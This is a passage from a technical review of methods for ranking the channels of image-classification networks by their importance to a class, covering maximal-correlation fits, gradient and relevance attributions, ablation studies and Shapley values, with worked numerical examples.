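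Breiman and Friedman tested how much ACE exaggerates correlations by generating 100 sets of 200 points from a formula with a true maximal correlation of 0.8165. The average correlation was 0.814 using the correct functions and 0.808 using the functions ACE found. The difference was just as small with sets of 100 points. This reassuring result may not apply to PCACE, because their test had one predictor and a strong relationship, while PCACE has many predictors and most channels in VGG-16 are weakly related to the score. In an example with two unrelated variables, Tibshirani got an ACE correlation of 0.124, compared with an ordinary correlation of −0.023.

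Fitting more components produces higher correlations by chance. Even ordinary linear regression, which is much less flexible than ACE, explains about $p/(n-1)$ of the variance when it fits $p$ components of pure noise to $n$ images, and the square root of that share is a typical correlation. A ranking picks out the highest correlation in the layer, which is larger still. The table gives approximate figures for 300 images, assuming that the channels are independent of one another and unrelated to the class.

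| Components per channel | Typical correlation | Highest of 64 channels | Highest of 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 98 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels and a top value just under 0.32. That value would be well above noise with one component per channel, only a little above it with ten, and below what noise alone would produce with 30. The last layer has 512 channels and a top value above 0.65, which is impressive unless the number of components is close to 100.

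Casacuberta and colleagues don't give the number of components, only that PCA reduced the size of the matrix by half. Maps in the last layers have 14×14 = 196 positions, so half would be 98, the worst case in the table. In the first layer, keeping half of 50,176 is impossible, because 300 images can supply at most 299 useful components. The published values also make the worst case unlikely, because many channels score below 0.32, and a regression on 98 components would hardly ever give so low a value, even on noise. The actual fits were probably much less flexible than the description suggests, but without knowing by how much, a reader can't tell how much of a value of 0.3 is real.

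If the number of components differs between layers, the values aren't comparable between layers either, which weakens the case for merging all the layers into one list. Casacuberta and colleagues also report no relevant correlation between the rankings for different ImageNet classes. We would see this if each class had its own channels, but also if the rankings were mostly noise.

ACE's results can also be misleading when the relationship between variables is weak. In *Some Observations on ACE Methodology*, a comment published with the 1985 article, Buja and Kass ran Breiman and Friedman's program on 391 points spread evenly over an ellipse, changing the ellipse's shape to vary the correlation. As the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.34, the functions ACE selected changed from parabolas to nearly straight lines. Buja and Kass warn against reading the parabolas as remarkable discoveries about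 the data. The documentation for *acepack*, a standard R package for ACE, recommends a related method, AVAS, when correlations are low.

High values can mislead too. *On the importance of monotonicity constraints in maximal correlation* (2019) repeats an old complaint that maximal correlation "equals one too easily", and notes that this can happen even when two variables are almost independent. Buja and Kass give the example of data that fall into two separate clusters, one low on both variables and the other high on both. The maximal correlation is then exactly 1, whatever happens inside the clusters, because ACE can give every point in a cluster the same value. Pictures of a class might well divide like this, for example into goldfish in bowls and goldfish in ponds. If all the pond pictures had lower scores and lower activations than all the bowl pictures, the channel would get a nearly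 perfect value for separating the two groups, even if it were useless for ranking the pictures within either.

Two controls would settle much of the question of whether ACE is fitting noise. For a held-out test, we would fit the functions on 200 of the 300 photographs and calculate the correlation on the other 100. If ACE had fitted only noise, that correlation would be about zero. For a shuffled-score test, we would randomly reassign the 300 class scores to the photographs, run PCACE again, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times. The highest value in each shuffled run would show how high a layer's top channel can score by chance, with the same smoother and number of components as in the real run. Casacuberta and colleagues report neither test, but they published their code and data, so others could run both.

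It would also help to know whether the ranking is stable. Breiman and Friedman advise rerunning ACE on random subsets of the data when predictors are closely related, because the individual functions can then change a lot while the overall fit barely changes. A ranking can be checked the same way, by computing it separately on two random halves of the cat photographs. If the top five channels are quite different, there is little point in studying the 65 pictures.

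Even a stable correlation that passed both controls would not show whether the network uses the channel. Casacuberta and colleagues rule out ranking channels by switching them off one at a time because they say it takes too much computation. They leave pruning (removing channels to see what happens) to future work, along with a comparison against other definitions of importance, which they say "would also be necessary". A small test would take little computation, even if the full ranking takes a lot. It would switch off channel 6, then channel 24, and count how many of the 300 cats the network still recognises each time.

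## How do weights, gradients and relevance rank channels?

PCACE compares a channel's activation with the class score without using anything the network computes in between. But a researcher who has the network also has its weights, and can use them to calculate how a channel feeds into the score. Methods based on this calculation work on a single image, and most of them show whether the channel raises or lowers the score. They all assign zero to a channel that is only associated with the score, such as channel c in the three-channel example, which tracked the score perfectly but fed into nothing.

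### One step from the score

The calculation is easiest in networks such as ResNet-50, where the last convolutional maps are one step away from the class scores. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and each class score is a weighted sum of the means:

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\bar A_k$$

Here $\bar A_k$ is the mean of channel $k$'s activation map, $w_k^c$ is the channel's weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant.

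Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) ranked channels by these weights, $w_k^c$, in a short section near the end of *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a paper mainly about heatmaps. They called the top channels the "class-specific units". They used a modified version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. When the network was trained on ImageNet, the top channels for Lakeland terrier responded to dog faces and body fur. When it was trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, the top channels for living room responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. Zhou and colleagues compared the network to a bag of words in which each word is a channel. They showed only three channels for each of a few classes, so the examples illustrate the ranking but don't test it.

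AlexNet and VGG-16 normally pass their last feature maps through several fully connected layers, so they have no single weight for each channel and class. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a new convolutional layer and pooling, and trained the networks further. The error rate of their VGG network rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. A bigger drawback is that the ranking describes the modified network, whose last convolutional layer didn't exist in the original.

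A weight is only a sensitivity, so it leaves out how active the channel is. The table shows four hypothetical channels for Lakeland terrier.

| Channel | Weight for terrier | Mean activation on terriers | Weight times mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Dog face | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Tartan collar | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

The collar channel ranks first by weight, although it adds almost nothing to the score of a typical terrier. The grass channel ranks first by activation, although it lowers the score. Only the product measures contribution. Because the weight is the same for every image, averaging the contributions over a set $X$ of terrier photographs just means multiplying the weight by the average activation:

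$$I_k=w_k^c\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\bar A_k(x)$$

Real networks should produce fewer cases like the collar. On each terrier photograph, training raises a channel's terrier weight in proportion to the channel's mean activation, so these photographs add little to the weight of a channel that hardly fires on terriers. Differences in scale are more likely to cause problems, because a channel with small activations needs a large weight to have much effect. Zhou and colleagues don't compare the two rankings. Ranking by weight has the advantage that it needs no images.

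The product also helps examine why the network chose one class over another. Replacing $w_k^c$ with the channel's weight for terrier minus its weight for a rival breed gives the channel's contribution to the difference between the two scores.

### Why the methods agree in the last layer

Several methods designed for deeper problems give exactly this product when applied to the maps that feed the pooling step.

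Activation times gradient multiplies every value in the map by the gradient of the score at that position and adds up the results. If the map has $N$ positions, the gradient is $w_k^c/N$ at each of them, so

$$\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}=\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\,\frac{w_k^c}{N}=w_k^c\,\bar A_k$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over activations from a baseline up to the actual values, then multiplies that average by the change in activation. Here the gradient is constant, so with a baseline of zero the result equals activation times gradient. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, that integrated gradients reduces to activation times gradient whenever the layers after the channel are linear. Setting the channel to zero removes the term $w_k^c\bar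 A_k$ from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the score falls by exactly that amount.

The three methods agree only if they use the same baseline. If the baseline is each channel's average activation over all images instead of zero, all three give $w_k^c$ times the difference between the channel's activation and that average. A channel that is equally active on every image then gets a score of zero, which is often what we want. The methods also agree only for the class score, because the softmax that produces the probabilities isn't linear. In ResNet-50, the agreement applies to the 2,048 maps that the network obtains by adding the last convolution's output to the shortcut and replacing negative values with zero, not to the output of the last convolution alone.

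So in this layer there is nothing to gain from the more elaborate methods.

### Gradients in earlier layers

Between an earlier channel and the class score, the network replaces negative values with zero, often several times. The effect of a channel then depends on how active it already is and on what the other channels are doing. Suppose two channels in an earlier layer, $p$ and $q$, have values of 4 and 1 on some image, and the rest of the network computes

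$$s=3\min(p,1)+q$$

$p$ contributes 3 of the score's 4 points, but raising $p$ above 1 doesn't change the score. Networks can easily produce this levelling off, or saturation, because $\min(p,1) = p-\max(0,p-1)$ when $p$ is positive.

The simplest way to rank earlier channels is by how much a small change in each would change the output. Lo, Cohen and Ding, in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), average this sensitivity over the images of a class and call the result the class gradient. A channel has one gradient per position, so they combine the positions by taking the square root of the sum of squares:

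$$G_k(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{\partial y_c(x)}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad \delta_k=\sqrt{\sum_{u,v}G_k(u,v)^2}$$

where $y_c$ is the network's output for the class. They developed the method on a very small network, with 23 convolutional channels, that recognises 15 people from photographs of their faces. The average is meaningful only if different photographs of a person produce similar gradients. Lo and colleagues checked this for three photographs of each of three people and found that the patterns were similar, though they call the check preliminary.

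Squaring removes the sign, so $\delta_k$ can't separate channels that support a class from channels that count against it. The gradient also doesn't measure how much a unit "contributes" to the output, although Lo and colleagues describe it that way. In the example above, $p$ supplies most of the score but has a gradient of zero, and $q$ ranks first.

Activation times gradient comes closer to a contribution:

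$$C_k=\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}$$

It estimates how far the score would fall if the channel were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the channel is reduced. This assumption explains why it agreed closely with one-at-a-time ablation in the experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues, and why it is sometimes wrong. In the example, it still gives $p$ a contribution of zero.

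The estimate can also be too large. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a channel that has no effect until it passes a threshold, with a score of $\max(0,y-1)$. If $y$ is 1.1, the score is only 0.1, but activation times gradient gives the channel 1.1. (The example as they print it has $y$ slightly below 1, where the gradient would be zero, so it needs this small correction.)

### Integrated gradients and conductance

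Both errors come from looking at the gradient in only one place. Integrated gradients instead raises the activations gradually from a baseline and adds up the effect along the way. One version moves every activation in the layer in a straight line from its baseline value $A'$ to its actual value $A$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k=\sum_{u,v}\big(A_k-A'_k\big)\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k}\right|_{A'+\alpha(A-A')}d\alpha$$

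As $p$ rises from 0 to 4, its gradient is 3 for the first quarter and 0 for the rest, so its contribution is $4\times3\times\tfrac14=3$, which is correct. The contribution of $q$ is 1, and the two contributions add up to the score.

Conductance follows a path through images instead. It starts with a black image $x'$ and gradually brightens it into the photograph $x$, passing through the images $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. At each step, it multiplies the change in the channel's activation by the gradient of the score:

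$$\mathrm{Cond}_k=\sum_{u,v}\int_0^1\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k}\,\frac{dA_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote this as a sum over pixels, with each pixel's influence on the score split among the channels it passes through. Their implementation was slow enough that they limited the ablation test to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that this sum equals integrated gradients along a curved path through the hidden layer, as in the formula above, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

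The straight path through the hidden layer may include combinations of activations that no image could produce. The path through images avoids this, but most of its images are unnaturally dark, and the network has probably never been trained on such images.

The two versions can also disagree about channels that are always active. Suppose a channel, like channel a in the three-channel example, has an activation of 2 on every image, including the black one. Its activation never changes along the image path, so its conductance is zero. The straight path from a baseline of zero would give it the full 6 points. Zero is the better score for finding out what distinguishes a class, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of starting image. A channel that is inactive on black images but equally active on every photograph would still get full credit.

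Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested how many channels they had to remove to change the network's prediction for an image. When they removed GoogLeNet's channels in order of conductance, they needed to remove an average of 3.7, and more than ten for only 3 of the 100 images. When they instead ranked channels by adding up the gradients along the path, without multiplying by the activations, removing the top ten changed only 5 of the 100 predictions. This is good evidence that a contribution is more useful than a sensitivity for finding channels the prediction depends on. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report the same test for activation times gradient, so their results don't show that conductance is better than that method.

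### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids gradients and works by dividing up the score. It starts with the class score at the output and moves backwards one layer at a time. Each value passes its relevance to the values below it in proportion to what they added to it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

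where $a_i$ is a value in the lower layer and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to value $j$ in the layer above. No relevance disappears on the way, so every layer has the same total. Summing $R_i$ over all positions in a channel's map gives the relevance of the channel.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) rank the channels of a layer in this way. They then trace the relevance of one chosen channel back to the pixels, blocking that of every other channel, to produce a heatmap of where in the photograph the evidence for that channel lies.

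An example from Achtibat and colleagues shows why ranking channels by activation isn't enough. Four channels in the last convolutional layer of a version of VGG-16 all respond to buttons and keys, and all four are active on a photograph of a remote control. But when they propagated the score for remote control, two channels that prefer round buttons had positive relevance, and one that prefers computer keys had negative relevance. On a photograph of a laptop, with the score for laptop, the signs were almost the opposite. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but mattered for typewriter keyboards.

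Channels can also be ranked by their relevance within part of an image. In one experiment, researchers used a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it and set the 20 channels with the most relevance inside the watermark to zero, one after another. These channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. High relevance therefore doesn't mean that a prediction depends on a channel.

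Relevance propagation is less of an alternative to gradients than it appears. Suppose the relevance of each value in the upper layer equals its activation times its gradient $g_j$. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, the activation of every active value equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_jg_j=a_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j=a_ig_i$$

The basic rule therefore gives activation times gradient again, as long as we include each filter's constant in the denominator. In our example, $p$ then gets a relevance of zero. If we leave the constants out, as Achtibat and colleagues do in their general formula, $p$ gets 3, so this choice can reverse the order of two channels.

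In practice, researchers use different rules for different layers. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) follows Achtibat and colleagues in using a rule for the convolutional layers that counts only positive weights. This makes the results more stable, because the denominator can't come close to zero through cancellation. But a channel then gets no negative relevance for suppressing a useful channel in the next convolutional layer, so any negative relevance has to come from the fully connected layers above. A ranking made with this rule is therefore better for finding channels that support a class than channels that count against it.

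### What the rankings cost

The table shows how each method divides the example's score of 4 and how many passes through the network it needs per image, where $m$ is the number of steps in the path.

| Method | Result for $p$ | Result for $q$ | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 1 | about $m$ forward and $m$ backward, through the later layers only |
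| Conductance, if $p$ and $q$ start at zero | 3 | 1 | about $m$ forward and $m$ backward |
| Relevance propagation, constants included | 0 | 1 | 1 forward, about 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation, constants left out | 3 | 1 | 1 forward, about 1 backward |

In the last layer, ranking channels by weight alone takes no passes through the network, and ranking them by weight times mean activation takes one forward pass per image. The backward methods produce values for every channel at once but for only one class, so ranking the channels for tabby as well as Egyptian cat takes another set of backward passes. Conductance can use the same $m$ images for every layer, but the straight path through a hidden layer needs a separate run for each layer.

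A computer has to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. With ten equal steps from 0 to 4, $p$ is below 1 at only two points, so $p$ gets $4\times3\times\tfrac{2}{10}=2.4$ instead of 3. The contributions then add up to 3.4, but the score is 4. A researcher can compare these two totals and add more steps if the gap is large.

On one graphics card, Melander and colleagues needed 293 milliseconds per image to calculate integrated gradients with ten steps for the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, and 93 milliseconds for a version of activation times gradient. All 50,000 ImageNet validation images took them 4.1 hours with integrated gradients and 1.3 hours with the simpler method. At those speeds, ranking the channels for one class from 300 photographs would take about a minute and a half and half a minute, respectively. The simpler method therefore saves little time for someone interested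 in a few classes, and its speed is a weak reason to accept the errors that saturation causes.

### Contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues applied integrated gradients to each of those 50,000 images, using the version with a path through images, which is mathematically the same as conductance. They then summed the values over all positions in each channel, producing a table for each layer with one row per channel and one column per image.

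They measured how unevenly the contributions are spread over the channels with the Hoyer index. For contributions $m_1,\dots,m_n$ it is

$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_k|m_k|\big/\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2}}{\sqrt n-1}$$

which is 0 if all the channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. Contributions had a higher index than activations in every layer they examined, and the index rose with depth. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect only a few channels. It suggests that a short list will cover more of the score in the later layers than in the early ones, and that many channels are active on an image without affecting the result much.

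Adding up a channel's contributions across positions hides the fact that it can raise the score in one part of the photograph and lower it in another, so Melander and colleagues also totalled the positive and negative values separately. In early layers, the sizes of the two totals were highly correlated, so channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative ones too. The correlation weakened with depth, as each channel came to mostly raise or mostly lower the score. They suggest that early channels need both signs to remove the overlap between neighbouring parts of an image, much as cells in the retina do.

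The positive and negative parts can be highly correlated without cancelling, since one could always be five times as large as the other. But where they are close in size, the net contribution is small, so a channel will rank low even if both parts are large. For early layers, it would be safer to rank positive and negative contributions separately.

### Groups of channels

A ranking scores each channel separately, but a network may use several together. To look for such groups, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions in each layer. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few patterns, which they call modes. A mode assigns a weight to every channel, and a loading measures how strongly the mode is present in each image. Melander and colleagues allowed three times as many modes as channels and used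 only positive contributions.

The autoencoder was trained without class labels. Afterwards, the researchers correlated each mode's loadings with whether an image belonged to a given class. The modes tracked classes more closely than single channels did. They also tracked classes more closely than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. The mode that best matched the panda class had a correlation of 0.6 with the average contributions on panda images. A class-specific ranking by mean contribution would therefore have found some of the same channels, but not the same pattern.

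They then used the modes to choose channels for ablation. For black widow spiders, they took the two modes that best matched the class and removed the 2% of channels that ranked highest in them, which would be about 41 channels in a layer with 2,048. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. They also combined the modes associated with dogs. Removing the highest-ranked channels in some of the later layers left the network unable to recognise dogs but did not affect most other classes.

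This is stronger evidence than a set of plausible pictures, because it shows that the selected channels affect one class much more than others. Across randomly chosen classes, eliminating the class also took fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. However, Melander and colleagues did not compare contribution modes with a plain ranking by mean contribution, which might have found channels that work just as well.

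Melander and colleagues calculated contributions to the highest class score on each image, rather than to the score of one fixed class. If the network mistook a black widow for another spider, the contributions for that image are to the other spider's score. A ranking for black widow should use the black widow score on every image. Melander and colleagues also tried the difference between the two highest scores on each image and found that contributions to it were about as sparse.

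### Choosing channels in more than one layer

Groups can also extend across layers, because a later channel depends on earlier ones. Achtibat and colleagues trace these connections by starting with a relevant channel and finding which channels in the layer below contributed most to it. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, they started with a VGG-16 channel that responds to animals on branches. They found channels below it for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

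This search is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice in one layer before looking at the next. Xiong and colleagues point out that it often misses the most relevant combination, though they don't say in their main text how often. Suppose channel A in the upper layer has 60% of the relevance, split equally among three lower channels, so each pair has 20%. Channel B has the other 40%, and its pair with one lower channel has 35%. A greedy search would choose A and end up with a 20% pair.

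Xiong and colleagues avoid this by calculating the joint relevance of channels in different layers. Their basic unit is a walk, a route through the network with one value $n_l$ in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the relevance of the output multiplied by the share passed back at every step:

$$R(n_0,\dots,n_L)=R(n_L)\prod_{l=1}^{L}R(n_{l-1}\mid n_l)$$

The joint relevance of two channels is the sum of the relevance of all walks that go through both. The program can compute this without listing the walks if it propagates relevance as usual, blocks every channel except one in the upper layer, and measures how much relevance reaches each channel in the lower layer.

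In the last two convolutional layers of VGG-16, the most relevant pair of channels for a photograph of a tench highlighted the fish's body, and the most relevant pair for a photograph of whales highlighted their fins. The tench result contrasts with the hands and people that Hohman and colleagues found in the early layers of GoogLeNet, but it comes from one pair of channels on one photograph, in much later layers of a different network.

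To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues compared it with the effects of switching channels off. Let $s_{-1}$ and $s_{-2}$ be the class score without one channel or the other, and $s_{-12}$ the score without both. They calculated

$$C=s-s_{-1}-s_{-2}+s_{-12}$$

This measures how much the two channels' effects overlap. If all the evidence from a fin channel reaches the score through a whale channel, removing either one loses that evidence, and removing both loses it only once. On 100 ImageNet images, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53 with this overlap. The correlation was 0.0005 for the sum of the two channels' separate relevances and 0.04 for the fall in the score after removing both.

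The comparison favors joint relevance because the other two measures aren't designed to estimate overlap. A pair of channels can have a large total effect even if their individual effects don't overlap. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the test on groups of activations instead of single channels, the advantage was much smaller, with correlations of 0.40 for joint relevance, 0.33 for separate relevances and 0.34 for the fall in the score.

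Calculating every pair in those two layers of VGG-16 takes a forward pass, a backward pass to the upper layer, and 512 short backward steps, one for each upper channel. This is manageable for one image, but it produces 262,144 values, and a class-specific ranking would have to average them over many images. Someone who only wants to know which lower channels feed a particular upper channel needs just one of the 512 steps.

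## How does switching channels off rank them?

Gradients and relevance estimate what a channel adds to the score while the network runs normally. Ablation is more direct. The researcher switches off one channel at a time and records the loss of class accuracy. For channel $k$ and class $c$, the importance is

$$\Delta_k^c=\mathrm{acc}_c-\mathrm{acc}_c^{-k}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_c$ is the share of the class's images that the network recognises and $\mathrm{acc}_c^{-k}$ is the same share without the channel. Sorting the channels by $\Delta_k^c$ gives a class-specific ranking.

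Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, call this kind of measurement the "oracle". To shrink networks by removing the least important channels, they looked for criteria that need less compute, and judged each by how well it approximated the measured effect of removing each channel. Their oracle uses the network's loss on a whole dataset instead of its accuracy on one class.

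However, class accuracy is a coarse measure. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, so $\Delta_k^c$ changes in steps of two percentage points, and many of the 4,224 channels in VGG-16 are bound to tie at or near zero. Measuring the fall in the class score would break the ties but would also bring back the problem of channels that raise every class's score equally.

### Do class-selective channels matter?

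Many researchers had assumed that the channels worth studying are the ones that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test this. They measured how selective a channel is with

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's mean activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. A channel that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

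Morcos and colleagues then switched off each channel and measured how much this worsened the network's loss on test images. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing the more selective channels did less damage (a rank correlation of −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, removing selective channels again did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective channels, or synthesising images that excite them, "may be misleading". DeepMind (2018), where they worked, announced that selective neurons are "no more important" than non-selective ones, but did not specify what they are important for.

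Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring how much removing a channel lowers accuracy on each class. They tested channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in that layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

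Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective channels matter less to overall accuracy, but they also found that removing a more selective channel lowers accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

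Removing any channel changes the classification of a few borderline images, so the largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will look substantial partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random combinations of channels, each a single direction in the layer's activation space. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than they did when single channels were removed.

Selectivity is still a poor substitute for ablation. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class a channel's removal would hurt most, using the channel's selectivity for every class. On channels from new networks, it was right 38% of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but someone who infers a channel's main class from its activations will probably be wrong more often than right.

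Ablation shows only what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on a channel, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. A small residual network for CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when they reduced its average selectivity almost to zero, and another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, gained over 2% from a milder penalty. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests, based on these results, that selectivity may be a "red herring".

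A ranking describes one trained network. If that network recognises fewer bedrooms when its bed channel is removed, the channel matters in that network, even though a network can classify well without selective channels. It is therefore better to rank channels by the effect of removing them than by how selective they look.

### Removing several channels: the ski resort

A class rarely depends on one channel, so Zhou and colleagues also removed channels in groups, choosing them greedily. They removed the channel whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most, measured all the remaining channels again in the altered network, and repeated the process. Averaged over all the classes, removing the first five channels lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels changed almost nothing. The researchers seem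 to have chosen the channels and measured the drop in accuracy on the same images, which would make the drop look somewhat larger than it would on new ones.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by ranking the channels on training images and testing on held-out ones. It ranks the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places by the effect of switching each one off alone. For ski resorts, the top four channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

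They measure class accuracy as two-way accuracy, which is how well the network separates ski resorts from all other scenes when the two groups count equally. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Channels removed | Two-way accuracy for ski resort | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
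| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Two-way accuracy understates the loss. A network that never answered "ski resort" would still score 50% by being right about every other scene. If the intact network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, its 81.4% accuracy means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognises 28% without the top four channels and 7% without the top 20.

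The last row shows the reverse experiment, in which Bau and colleagues kept only the top 20 channels. The network still recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before, but hardly anything else. So these channels are close to sufficient for the class as well as necessary, at least in this layer (the 12 earlier layers stayed intact). The pattern held across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels left a two-way accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Melander and colleagues got much the same result for black widows by choosing channels according to their gradient-based contributions.

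Bau and colleagues describe overall accuracy as "hardly affected" by the loss of the top 20 channels, but a fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 classes adds up to about 256 points. Ski resorts can account for only about 56 of these by the calculation above. Other classes therefore lost around 200 points between them, so the channels matter to them too. Much of this loss was probably in other snowy scenes.

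The same ranking also helped explain how a network can be fooled. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The change weakened the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree channels and strengthened those of the bed, head and sofa channels. Across 1,000 such images, the channels whose responses changed most were those that single ablation had ranked as important to the original or false class.

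### When two channels can replace each other

Single ablation, which switches off one channel at a time, underestimates a channel's importance when another channel can do the same job. Suppose channels $p$ and $q$ both respond to stripes, and the network recognises 90% of zebras if at least one is on and none if both are off.

| Channels on | Zebras recognised |
|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 90% |
| $p$ only | 90% |
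| $q$ only | 90% |
| neither | 0% |

Switching off either $p$ or $q$ alone changes nothing, because the other compensates. Both channels therefore get an importance of 0, even though the network can't recognise any zebras with both off. A third channel $r$, for grass, that adds five points of its own would rank above both.

Greedy ablation does find the pair, but late. It removes $r$ first, because only $r$ has a visible effect. It must then remove $p$ or $q$, though neither has a visible effect alone, before the other's 90-point effect appears. In a real network, it would first remove every channel with even a small effect of its own.

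Redundant channels are likely to be common. Bau and colleagues found that a single layer had several channels for aeroplanes and several for heads. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work in which removing selective channels one at a time suggested they didn't matter, but removing them cumulatively suggested they did.

Training also affects how much channels duplicate each other's information. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information into several channels. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, overall accuracy fell by only 2%, but the largest drop in any class's accuracy from removing a single channel there became much smaller. The largest drops in the layer below grew, possibly because the information had moved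 there. Small effects from removing single channels may therefore mean either that no channel matters much or that other channels duplicate the important ones.

### Sharing the credit: Neuron Shapley

Neuron Shapley, the method of Ghorbani and Zou, deals with spares by measuring a channel's effect in many partly dismantled versions of the network. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ channels, and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ are on. The value of channel $i$ is

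$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is what the channel adds to the group $S$. The formula averages this over all groups of the same size, then over all sizes.

In the zebra example, there are only two groups to consider for $p$. It adds 90 points to an empty network and 0 to a network that already has $q$, so

$$\phi_p=\tfrac12\big[(90-0)+(90-90)\big]=45$$

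The value of $q$ is also 45, and the two values add up to the network's 90 points. The grass channel always adds five points, so its value is 5 and it drops to third place.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this rule because it is the only way of dividing up the performance that meets three conditions. A channel that never changes the performance gets zero, interchangeable channels get equal values, and when two performance measures are added together, each channel's value is the sum of its values under the two measures. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which uses Shapley values for neural units in general, lists a fourth condition, that the values add up to the total.

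If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. By the condition about sums, a channel's overall value is then the average of its values for the classes. A channel with a value of 20 points for zebras and zero for the other 999 ImageNet classes has an overall value of 0.02 points, so an overall ranking would rank it low.

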